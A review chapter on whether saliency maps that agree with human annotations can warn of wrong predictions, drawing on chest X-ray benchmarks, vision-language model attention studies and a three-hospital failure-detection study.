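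## Whether wrong predictions agree less with human annotations than right ones

Some wrong predictions have saliency maps that lie squarely on the annotated region, but a few sorted examples do not show how common such errors are. If wrong predictions generally agreed less with human annotations than right ones, a low score would be a useful warning even if its cause were unknown. Researchers can check this on data with both human annotations and correct answers. Several studies found that wrong predictions agree somewhat less, while others found almost no difference. Part of the gap comes from how researchers computed the scores, and part may come from the size of the objects.

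### Radiologists as the standard

The best-known comparison on medical images is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), in which Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference regions by outlining the findings on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and picked the most representative point for each, which gave a human score to compare the methods with. Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging (AIMI) distributes the annotations as the CheXlocalize dataset.

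Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24.0% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in IoU was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. The radiologists did not agree perfectly with each other either, and the second group's highest average IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

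A network can classify well even when its saliency maps agree poorly with human annotations. For support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, the classification AUROC was 0.97, but the IoU was only 0.16 and the map's highest point fell on the device in 36% of cases. Thin tubes are hard to trace with Grad-CAM, whose grid here had only 14 by 14 positions. Baniecki and colleagues interpreted the benchmark as attributing such results to the saliency methods, but Saporta and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to know whether the method or the network was at fault.

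These figures cover only X-rays with both a map and a radiologist's outline, because Saporta and colleagues did not want to penalize a saliency method for the network's mistakes. The figures therefore exclude false positives and do not compare right decisions with wrong ones.

### What the link with confidence measures

Another analysis in the same benchmark comes closer to the question. Across 2,365 pairs of an X-ray and a finding, the network's probability for the finding had a rank correlation of 0.285 with the IoU of its Grad-CAM map. The relation was weak, and in a straight-line fit, IoU rose by only 0.11 as the probability went from 0 to 1. The analysis included false positives and missed findings, but part of the correlation comes from how it scored them.

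When the probability was below a chosen level, Saporta and colleagues replaced the map with a blank one, so that it matched the network's decision. A missed finding therefore gets an IoU of zero, because a blank map cannot overlap with an outline. A false positive also gets zero, because there is no outline for its map to overlap with. (When map and outline are both blank, the IoU is zero divided by zero. Ten findings on 668 X-rays make 6,680 pairs, so the 2,365 pairs in the analysis are presumably those with a map, an outline or both.)

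These zeros have nothing to do with where the evidence was in the image. An invented example shows how much they can matter:

| Decision | Probability | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | 0.10 | 0 |
| Missed finding | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correctly flagged | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Correctly flagged | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Correctly flagged | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Correctly flagged | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| False positive | 0.95 | 0 |
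| False positive | 0.97 | 0 |

Among the four correctly flagged findings, the rank correlation between probability and IoU is zero. Adding the two missed findings raises it to 0.72, and adding the false positives as well brings it back to zero. If the false positives had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.65, the correlation would be 0.69. Missed findings thus raise the correlation, while the effect of false positives depends on their probabilities. In a reasonably good classifier, false positives tend to have lower probabilities than correct detections, so they probably contribute to the correlation too.

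The probability of a finding also differs from confidence in a yes-or-no decision. A network that gives a real collapsed lung a probability of 0.02 is confident and wrong, but this analysis counts the case as low confidence with low agreement, which strengthens the correlation. The correlation of 0.285 therefore doesn't show that confident errors have low agreement and could be caught by checking it.

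A second analysis avoided the built-in zeros by measuring hits instead of IoU and including only X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the finding. A higher probability was associated with more hits for only four of the ten findings. Saporta and colleagues call these X-rays true positives, but the set seems to include findings that the network missed, because every map has a highest point whatever the network decided.

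The size of the finding may explain some of what remains. In the same study, IoU was higher for larger findings and lower for those with long or irregular shapes. Large findings are probably also easier for a network to detect, so they would tend to get both a high probability and a high IoU, even if agreement provided no information about errors beyond what size provides.

### Errors on real abnormalities

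Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined wrong predictions in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, and compared them with boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. The maps matched the boxes poorly even when the predictions were correct. The highest score for any network was 0.153 on a measure of how much of the saliency lies inside the boxes, which left little room for wrong predictions to score lower.

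In one group of errors, the X-ray showed a real abnormality but the network gave it the wrong name. Across the three networks, the maps for these false positives put 9.8% more saliency on the abnormal regions than expected by chance. The difference was modest but highly statistically significant (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶). An analyst who compared such a map with the box around the real abnormality could find good agreement even though the diagnosis was wrong.

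Zain and colleagues also divided missed findings into "attentive" ones, where the map was on the finding, and "blind" ones, where it was not. For one network, a vision transformer called Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every enlarged heart it missed.

The 51.4% needs some caution, because it depends on how much saliency must fall on a finding before a miss counts as attentive. An enlarged heart takes up a large area in the middle of the picture, so even a diffuse map will cover much of it. Zain and colleagues also made maps for the category that the network ranked highest, a rule that excluded collapsed lungs and two other findings from the study. If they applied this rule to the misses, the map explained the finding ranked highest, not the one the network missed. But Swin-B's maps changed completely when its weights were randomised, so they depended on what the network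 had learned. One of the other networks, DenseNet-121, narrowly failed that test.

Agreement appears more closely related to accuracy when models are compared with each other. In *Is our attention misplaced?*, Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays, and another such pair on mammograms. On the chest X-rays, the transformer had 77.4% accuracy and 94.7% agreement, while the convolutional network had 70.4% accuracy and 88.1% agreement. On the mammograms, the transformer had 95.5% accuracy and 97.0% agreement, while the convolutional network had 90.3% accuracy and 94.9% agreement.

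The agreement figures are high partly because the formula counts every pixel with the same value in the map and the annotation, including pixels that neither marks. A blank map would score 95% against a box that covers 5% of the image, and 100% on a healthy patient's X-ray with no box. Zhu and colleagues also used a different saliency method for each type of network, so the methods may have caused the difference. *XBench* (2025) found a similar link on chest X-rays, where vision-language models that were better at recognising findings were also better at locating them.

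Agreement with human annotations can be higher for more accurate models without being higher for a model's right predictions than for its wrong ones. Suppose model A has an average IoU of 0.2 on both right and wrong answers, and model B, which is more accurate, has an average of 0.4 on both. An IoU of 0.4 on one of model B's answers then doesn't help us tell whether that answer is right.

### The right place and the wrong answer

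Studies of vision-language models provide the most direct evidence that a model can use the right part of the picture and still make an error. Most of these studies measure attention instead of computing a saliency map. Measuring attention requires access to the model's internals, so the studies mainly cover small models with public weights.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, with a box around the text that contains the answer. Some patches of a picture attract attention whatever the question is. To correct for this, they divided the attention for each question by the attention for a general request to describe the image. They then computed

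attention ratio = relative attention inside the answer's box / average relative attention inside boxes of the same size

A ratio above 1 means that the model attends to the answer's box more than to an average box of the same size. Because the boxes are equal in size, large objects don't get a higher ratio just for being large. In all four models, the ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

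According to Zhang and colleagues, the models lacked enough detail. One model answered "ama" when the sign read "moma", so it had evidently found the right sign. In another case, a model answered "white" when asked for the type of a bird, but gave "egret" a higher probability as the image zoomed in on the bird. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving models an enlarged crop of the box around the answer along with the original photograph. The table shows accuracy in percent for text that covers less than 0.5% of the image (small) and at least 5% (large).

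| Model | Small text | Small text with crop | Large text | Large text with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 | 70.0 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

Cropping helped most with small text, as expected if the models could not make out the letters. But cropping also locates the answer for the model, so the improvement alone doesn't show whether the models had failed to find the text or failed to read it. The conclusion that they mostly failed to read it also depends on the attention ratios.

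Later studies of other tasks also found that models can attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly. Liu and colleagues describe cases where the deeper layers attended to the evidence, but the model declined to answer, invented something that was not there, or gave an answer that was only partly correct. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) studied models that read long texts rendered as images. Attention to the relevant passage was slightly lower when the answer was wrong, most visibly in one family of models, but it stayed well above attention to the rest of the text.

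Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R3Sieve*, measured how common such errors are for questions about small objects in high-resolution pictures. In 80.0% to 93.9% of wrong answers, at least one layer of the model attended to all the objects people marked as relevant. This criterion is lenient, since a model has dozens of layers and only one needs to meet it.

Other experiments by Cao and colleagues support the idea that many errors arise later. Reversing only the order of the answer options changed between 19% and 46% of one model's answers, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, averaging the model's scores over different orders and subtracting the preferences it had without seeing the image raised accuracy from 81.7% to 88.5%, which removed more than a third of the errors. This correction changed how the answer was chosen from the scores, without directing the model to a different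 part of the picture.

Two studies found a clearer difference between right and wrong answers. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) compared 100 right and 100 wrong answers to questions about whether an object is present in a picture. It measured the share of attention-based interaction between patches of the picture that passed through the relevant region. This share averaged 13.1% for right answers and 4.2% for wrong ones. It naturally grows with the size of the object, so some of the gap could be due to the wrong answers concerning smaller objects.

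*Mind's Eye* (2026) used multiple-choice visual puzzles with pictures as the options. Attention to the correct option correlated with accuracy at 0.34, or 0.41 after correcting for patches that attract attention regardless of content. The reference region was the answer itself, not the evidence for it, so a model may attend to the correct option because it has already chosen it. Even among the quarter of puzzles with the most attention to the correct option, accuracy was well below the human level of over 80%.

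These results are less contradictory than they seem. If the attention ratio were 2 for wrong answers and 4 for right ones, the model would be attending to the right place in both cases, but the ratio would still help to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference between right and wrong answers, while *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* reported a threefold difference. The studies used different models, questions and formulas, and none reports how well agreement would separate individual right answers from wrong ones.

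A map's concentration on one spot is a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct, though it may also lead people to trust the map. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, measured how spread out the attention was and how many separate areas it covered, without comparing it with human annotations. Over 3,090 answers from three models, these measures had correlations of −0.012 and 0.001 with correctness. The attended areas still affected the output: covering the top 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in the two models for which they report this test.

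### Two kinds of error

A model can go wrong because it relies on the wrong part of the input, like the network that used snow to predict "arctic fox", or because it misinterprets the right part, like the model that read "moma" as "ama". An agreement score can reveal only the first kind of error, because it only compares the positions marked by the map with those marked by annotators. The map marks the same positions on the sign whether or not the model reads the word correctly, so the score against the annotated box is the same in both cases.

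Misinterpretation covers several kinds of failure. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated some of them by asking follow-up questions, without saliency maps. One model placed the Mukden Palace in Beijing instead of Shenyang, and when asked whether the picture showed the Mukden Palace, it answered that the building was the Forbidden City. In another case, a model recognised a moth's species but gave the wrong native region for it. In both cases, a saliency map that highlighted the palace or the moth would agree with a human annotation.

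Vo and colleagues counted something as recognised if the model answered yes to its name and no to three false names. If the original answer was wrong, they repeated the question with the name included. The table shows the lowest and highest values among four models, as shares of all questions.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | People, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognised | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
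| Recognised, right only when the question gave the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognised, wrong even when the question gave the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Most of these errors occurred after the model had recognised what was in the picture. These proportions do not apply to ordinary image classification, because Vo and colleagues chose questions that require factual knowledge and removed any that a model could answer from a blank image. They also warn that the categories reflect the results of particular tests and do not establish what caused each error. For example, a model might recognise a moth well enough to confirm its name but represent it too vaguely to recall where it lives.

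Other evidence places the difference between right and wrong answers late in the computation. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports that the part of the model that processes the picture encoded the altered details correctly, but the model then counted them wrongly. Mann and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a model's internals whether its answer would be right. Attention from all 32 layers gave an AUROC of 0.73, while the internal state at a single layer gave 0.96 on yes-or-no questions about objects. For the knowledge questions, Vo and colleagues found that the model's state at the end of the question predicted success much better than its state at the end of the image.

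The same two kinds of error occur in text. Suppose a reviewer calls a beer's smell "not at all unpleasant", an annotator marks those words, and a classifier predicts a poor rating because it mishandles the double negative. A faithful saliency map would mark exactly those words, so the agreement score would be high.

### How far agreement could separate right from wrong

Misinterpretation limits how well agreement can detect errors, even with a perfect saliency map. Take a simple score that is 1 if the model used the right evidence and 0 if it did not. Let p be the share of right predictions that score 1, and q the share of wrong predictions that do. In a random pair of one right and one wrong prediction, the right one scores higher with probability p(1 − q), and the two tie with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

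AUROC for failure detection = 0.5 + (p − q)/2

If every right prediction uses the right evidence and 80% of the wrong ones do too, the AUROC is 0.60. At 93.9%, the upper end of the range that Cao and colleagues found with their lenient criterion, it falls to 0.53. Right predictions that depend on shortcuts lower the AUROC further. A graded score such as IoU could do better if misclassified objects also tended to receive less saliency.

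Two earlier studies reported enough figures to calculate p and q. Gao and colleagues had people judge whether each map was reasonable for a network that classified a person as a man or a woman. Reich and colleagues removed objects from the input to test whether answers to questions about pictures were grounded.

| Study and model | Right predictions with good evidence (p) | Wrong predictions with good evidence (q) | AUROC |
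|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, ordinary training | 49.7% | 24.6% | 0.63 |
| Gao and colleagues, training on corrected maps | 83.3% | 73.4% | 0.55 |
| Reich and colleagues, UpDn | 27.2% | 23.1% | 0.52 |
| Reich and colleagues, OSCAR+ | 29.1% | 19.9% | 0.55 |
| Reich and colleagues, MMN | 32.1% | 18.6% | 0.57 |
| Reich and colleagues, VLR | 42.9% | 27.5% | 0.58 |

Wrong predictions had good evidence less often than right ones in every row, but most of the AUROCs are not far above 0.5, which an uninformative score would get. Unfaithful maps cannot be the only reason for weak results, because Reich and colleagues' results are weak too and their test does not depend on a saliency map. After Gao and colleagues trained on corrected maps, nearly three-quarters of the wrong predictions had a reasonable map, so a reasonable map became a poorer sign that the prediction was right.

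## Using saliency to warn of errors after a model is deployed

New X-rays at a hospital have no human annotations, so monitoring a classifier there requires a substitute for them that a computer can produce for every image. One option is a region that appears in every image of the same kind, such as the chest in a chest X-ray. Another is to have people judge some explanations in advance and train a second model to predict how they would judge new ones.

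### The chest as a stand-in

Chapagai and colleagues used the chest area of each X-ray. A segmentation program outlined the lungs and heart, and they drew the smallest convex shape around the outlines. They extended this shape at the bottom corners, where fluid around the lungs collects, and widened it slightly on all sides. The resulting region contained, on average, between 96.3% and 99.0% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal, depending on the hospital.

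For each saliency map they computed the anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the saliency inside the chest region divided by the region's share of the image:

E = (Σ_{u in R} L(u) / Σᵤ L(u)) / (|R| / |Ω|)

Here L(u) is the map's value at pixel u, with negative values set to zero, R is the chest region and Ω is the whole image. This is the lift formula with the whole chest in place of the lesion. If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the saliency, the enrichment is 1.6. A uniform map scores 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. If another hospital crops its X-rays so that the chest covers 80% of the image, the same 80% of saliency gives an enrichment of only 1.

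Enrichment can show that a map highlights a hospital tag in the corner or the patient's shoulder, but not that it highlights the wrong lung or a shortcut inside the chest, such as a pacemaker. At Stanford, when the convolutional network correctly flagged a finding that radiologists had outlined, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell outside the outline in 31% of cases. Yet fewer than 3% of the network's flags had an enrichment below 1.

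### Three sites and three hypotheses

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. Each network checked the NIH and Hanoi X-rays for 12 findings and the Stanford X-rays for 8, making 303,768 decisions in total. Panels of radiologists had agreed on the Stanford and Hanoi labels, with three or five radiologists per panel at Stanford and five in Hanoi. The NIH labels came from an automatic search of radiology reports and contain more mistakes.

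Both networks still ranked X-rays well at the new sites, but the thresholds chosen at NIH often worked poorly there. The convolutional network had found 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs (edema) at NIH, but it flagged only one of 121 at Stanford, even though its classification AUROC for edema there was still 0.83. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' flags were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

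Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses:

- Saliency maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Correct flags have higher enrichment than false positives.
- Adding enrichment to the network's confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

The results for the first hypothesis depended on the network. The convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings that could be compared at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others. A hospital could infer from a shift in either direction that its images differ from the training data, but not whether the network's decisions have become less reliable.

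### Right and wrong flags

The main measure of confidence was the decision margin. If p is the network's probability for a finding and t is the threshold, the margin is

m = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(t / (1 − t))

The network flags the finding when m is positive, and a larger distance from zero means more confidence. A second measure was how closely the network's probabilities for an X-ray and its mirror image agreed. The table shows the AUROC for detecting failures among flagged findings.

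| Network and site | Margin | Mirror agreement | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.484 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.487 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.618 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.524 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.536 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.522 |

The margin predicted errors only modestly well, but it beat enrichment in every row. Enrichment was clearly informative only for the convolutional network in Hanoi. The transformer's 0.524 at NIH was statistically above 0.5 but too close to it to be useful.

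According to Chapagai and colleagues, these results are weak because a network's confident false alarms also rest on strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence lies in the chest just as it does when the disease is real. The convolutional network's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong flags at all three sites.

To test the third hypothesis, they fitted two logistic regressions to predict whether a decision was right. The first used the margin and mirror agreement, and the second also used enrichment. They fitted both on half of the NIH test patients and evaluated them on the other half and the two new sites. This resembles what a hospital could do, since it would have to set up the monitor before it had labels for its own patients.

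| Site | Change for the convolutional network | Change for the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | +0.002 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | −0.023 | +0.002 |

These are changes in the AUROC for failure detection after adding enrichment. The 95% confidence intervals rule out any gain above 0.011, equivalent to ranking about 11 more pairs correctly in every thousand. This is more informative than only failing to find an effect, because it limits how large a benefit the study could have missed.

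In Hanoi, a simpler monitor worked better. For the convolutional network, the margin alone reached 0.685, compared with 0.669 for the margin with mirror agreement and 0.646 for all three measures together.

Enrichment and the margin were almost uncorrelated among flagged findings, even though the class activation map rearranges evidence that the score already summarises. The null result therefore does not mean that enrichment duplicated the margin. The location of the evidence was new information, but it had little to do with whether the flag was right.

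### Why the relation reversed

Enrichment made the monitor worse in Hanoi because its relationship to correctness was reversed there. Among NIH flags with the same margin and mirror agreement, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right, but the negative weight lowered their scores.

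The AUROC of the convolutional network's enrichment was also higher in Hanoi than at NIH when LIME or SHAP replaced Grad-CAM. On samples of up to 500 X-rays per site, it rose from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP.

The likeliest explanation is that the hospitals had different mixes of findings and errors. Maps for an enlarged heart are typically more concentrated on the chest than maps for an infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung. At NIH, the convolutional network's median enrichment was about 1.9 for the former and 1.4 for the latter. In the following invented example, every map for a finding has exactly these values:

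| Flagged finding | Enrichment | Hospital A: right | Hospital A: wrong | Hospital B: right | Hospital B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 1.9 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Infiltration | 1.4 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Within either finding, right and wrong flags have the same enrichment, so it can't be used to detect errors. But when we pool the two findings, its AUROC is 0.40 at hospital A and 0.60 at hospital B. The hospitals differ only in which finding the network gets wrong more often.

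The real data partly fit this pattern. When Chapagai and colleagues analysed each finding separately, the convolutional network's median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer together than the pooled values of 0.484 and 0.618. Enrichment was better than chance in 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site for the convolutional network and in none of 23 for the transformer. The margin was better than chance in 14 of the 20 for the convolutional network and 18 of the 23 for the transformer.

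The labels may also have contributed. Some false positives at NIH were probably real findings that the reports or the automatic search had missed, and their maps would look like those of correct flags. The X-rays also differed in direction. All those from Hanoi were taken from back to front, while 38% of the NIH test images and most of the Stanford images with a known direction were taken from front to back. The study does not separate these causes.

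A hospital could use local labels to find the right sign for enrichment's weight in its own patients. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the regression in Hanoi, the weight was positive (+0.348). Using the right sign prevented the harm but did not clearly improve the convolutional network's flags, whose AUROC rose by only 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024.

### What the Hanoi figures mean for 1,000 flags

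Of 1,000 positive calls by the convolutional network in Hanoi, about 566 would be wrong. Suppose a hospital has time to act on only 500 of the 1,000 calls. The table compares the results of choosing those 500 at random, by enrichment or by confidence.

| Flags kept | Wrong among the 500 kept | Right among the 500 kept | Wrong among the 500 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 283 | 217 | 283 |
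| Half with the highest enrichment | 252 | 248 | 314 |
| Most confident half | 211 | 289 | 355 |

Choosing flags by confidence avoids 72 more false alarms than choosing at random, and choosing by enrichment avoids 31 more. Neither rule makes it safe to ignore the flags it sets aside, because even the confidence rule would set aside 145 flags that mark real findings.

This is also the most favourable of the six settings for enrichment. At NIH, 63.6% of the same network's flags were wrong, and keeping only the half with the highest enrichment raised that share to 64.8%. If a hospital in Hanoi had learned from NIH to prefer flags with *low* enrichment, it would have kept the other half of its flags, and about 314 of those 500 would have been wrong.

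### What the score says about one patient

Suppose the network flags a finding in a patient in Hanoi. Before we consider its confidence or the map, the chance that the flag is wrong is about 57%. That chance falls to 42% if the flag is in the more confident half and rises to 71% if it is in the less confident half. If we split the flags by enrichment instead, the chance is 50% in the higher half, where the map is more concentrated on the chest, and 63% in the lower half.

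Even this small change overstates what enrichment adds, because the 50% and 63% are averages over a mixture of findings, and the doctor already knows which finding the network has flagged. If the flag is for an enlarged heart, the relevant comparison is with other flags for an enlarged heart. Within individual findings, enrichment rarely did better than chance.

An extremely low enrichment might still be worth acting on. If nearly all the saliency is on a tag in the corner, someone should look at the image again, whatever the average results are. But Chapagai and colleagues tested how well enrichment ranks all flags, not whether rare extreme values signal an error. A rule that rechecks only flags with extremely low enrichment would also miss most of the convolutional network's false positives, because fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1.

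The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were often close to uniform, and between 21% and 51% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, depending on the site and on whether the flags were correct. A hospital that treated every enrichment below 1 as a warning would have to review many flags and would be unlikely to find more errors than in a random sample.

### Missed findings

Among the decisions without a flag, higher enrichment for the convolutional network was associated with missed findings, the opposite of what a user might expect. Its AUROC was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. In Hanoi, a randomly chosen missed finding therefore had a more concentrated map than a randomly chosen correct negative about 78% of the time.

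Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the network found evidence for the disease in the chest but not quite enough to pass the threshold. A near miss is by definition close to the threshold, so the margin already captures it. The margin reached an AUROC of 0.842 in Hanoi, and adding enrichment to the monitor fitted at NIH improved the result by less than 0.002.

Refitting with local labels helped somewhat more than it had for flags. At Stanford, enrichment added 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi it added 0.024 for the convolutional network. These are the study's best results for enrichment, but they come from an exploratory analysis added after the prespecified one. They also depend on local labels, because the useful weight on enrichment was strongly negative at the new sites but close to zero at NIH.

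A hospital with a few hundred labelled cases could probably put them to better use than building a warning system. Chapagai and colleagues recommend first adjusting the thresholds and confidence scores. In the Stanford edema cases, the network ranked patients reasonably well but its threshold was far too high. Lowering it would address the missed findings directly, whereas a warning system would only help staff find them afterwards.

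### How far the hospital result extends

The study tested one summary of the saliency map. Chapagai and colleagues note that other summaries, such as how much different saliency methods disagree, might behave differently. A smaller region matched to the finding, such as the heart for a suspected enlarged heart, might also work better. This would be easy to try because the segmentation program already outlines the heart, but the evidence for many false alarms would also fall inside that outline.

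The study also did not use saliency methods designed for transformers, and it ran LIME and SHAP only on samples because they require so much computation. Some findings were rare at the new sites, with only 10 lung lesions and 16 collapsed lungs at Stanford, so the results for individual findings are imprecise. No radiologists took part, so the study does not show whether a person could extract more from the maps than the enrichment formula does.

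Two narrower studies of chest X-rays are consistent with this result. Zain and colleagues had concluded from the Hanoi collection alone that overlap with annotated boxes is not evidence of a correct diagnosis, but a study of one site could not have found the reversal. Chapagai and colleagues also cite *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which Mamun, Khansur and colleagues measured the share of saliency inside the lungs when a classifier was applied to new data. That share stayed largely stable while the network's probabilities became less accurate. The study compared whole groups of patients, so it did not test whether saliency can warn of individual errors, but it shows that monitoring only the maps could miss a general decline in reliability.

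### Learning from the map which text predictions are wrong

A fixed rule such as "saliency should be on the chest" may set the wrong expectation. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) instead trains a second model to learn which patterns of saliency go with errors. The first model was RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than today's, trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages from a collection called SQuAD. Ye and Durrett then gave it three other sets of questions, on which it made many more mistakes.

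For each answer, they used LIME or SHAP to assign every word an importance φᵢ. They then added up the importance of all words with the same property v:

F(v) = Σ_{i has property v} φᵢ

A property could be "proper noun in the question" or "verb in the passage". If the question names a person but the name had little influence on the answer, the model may have answered a different question. Ye and Durrett used these sums, along with simpler features, to train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 500 answers labelled right or wrong. No one had to mark the relevant words, but the method did need correct answers to questions from the new set.

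The comparison included three alternatives: the model's own probability, an earlier method by Kamath and colleagues that uses the top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the random forest with word types but no saliency. The last is the most important because it shows what saliency contributes. Ye and Durrett let the system answer only the questions with the highest scores, measured how closely its answers matched the correct ones, and averaged the result over all possible cut-offs. These averages, for which higher is better, are not AUROCs for failure detection.

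| Score | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Kamath and colleagues' method | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Word types without saliency | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Word types with LIME | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

Saliency helped on all three sets, but the gain was large only on SQuAD-Adv, where each passage has an added sentence containing a false answer. That sentence shares many words with the question, so a model can easily take its answer from there. A saliency map can in principle reveal this error, because the model is relying on the wrong part of the input. On the more natural questions of TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the gain over the same features without saliency was between 1 and 2 points.

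The learned rules also failed to transfer between SQuAD-Adv and the other sets. After learning from SQuAD-Adv, the random forest with LIME scored 72.9 on TriviaQA, while the model's own probability scored 76.7. The rules did transfer in both directions between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with gains of a little over one point.

Ye and Durrett focused on models that users cannot retrain. If users can retrain the model, the same 500 examples may be more useful as training data. After the model was trained further on them, its own probability scored 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above the random forest. On TriviaQA the random forest scored slightly higher, 78.7 to 77.6. LIME and SHAP also have to run the model many times for each question, which matters if the user pays per query.

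*CATfOOD* (2023), a follow-up, points to two weaknesses in the earlier work, which tried only saliency methods that treat the model as a black box and lost the meaning of words when it added up importance by word type. *CATfOOD* therefore also used methods based on gradients and attention, and added features that represent the meaning of the most important words.

How much saliency can add depends partly on how well the model's confidence already predicts errors. On SQuAD-Adv, using the model's probability to predict which answers were right gave 62.6% accuracy, barely better than assuming every answer was right (62.1%). *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers when it combined the softmax probability with a signal from the network's internal features, not from saliency maps. The gain was small where the probability already ranked predictions well,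 and largest for weak networks and natural changes in the data. A lack of room for improvement cannot explain the X-ray results, though, because the margin there reached only 0.61 to 0.69.

Confidence is also the standard baseline for methods that don't use saliency maps. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025), which bases its warnings on concepts that people can understand, compares them with the highest softmax probability and cites earlier evidence that no other score did better across a wide range of datasets and networks. Beating chance or another explanation-based warning is not enough to show that an explanation-based warning should be used in place of confidence.

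### Deferring and rejecting

After a warning, the system usually withholds the prediction (rejection) or passes the case to a person (deferral). According to Chapagai and colleagues, Ademola and Bodhani's *Explainable AI for Chest X-Ray Diagnostics* (2026) combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which cases to defer, and reported marginal gains. That study used only one dataset, so it could not test whether the relation between explanations and errors reverses across datasets.

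*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) proposes rejecting predictions whose explanations are poor, whether or not the predictions are likely to be wrong, because a poor explanation can mislead the user even when the prediction is right. Its system, REX, scores the quality of each explanation and withholds both the prediction and the explanation if the score is below a threshold. The score comes from a classifier that takes the importance of each feature, a measure of faithfulness, and a measure of how much the explanation varies when the same method runs again. People judge explanations only during training, so REX needs no human annotation for a new case.

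Stradiotti and colleagues compared REX, on tabular data instead of images, with the predictor's confidence, with how unusual the input or the explanation was, and with an adapted version of PASTA, a model that predicts how people rate explanations. In the table below, the AUROC is the chance that a good explanation scores above a poor one. It does not measure how well the scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

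| Task | REX | Confidence | Unusual input | Unusual explanation | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Asleep or awake | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Income | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Football shots, judged by people | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The 0.24 means that the predictor's explanations tended to be worse when it was more confident about whether someone was asleep. A hospital that rejected only uncertain predictions would keep many badly explained ones.

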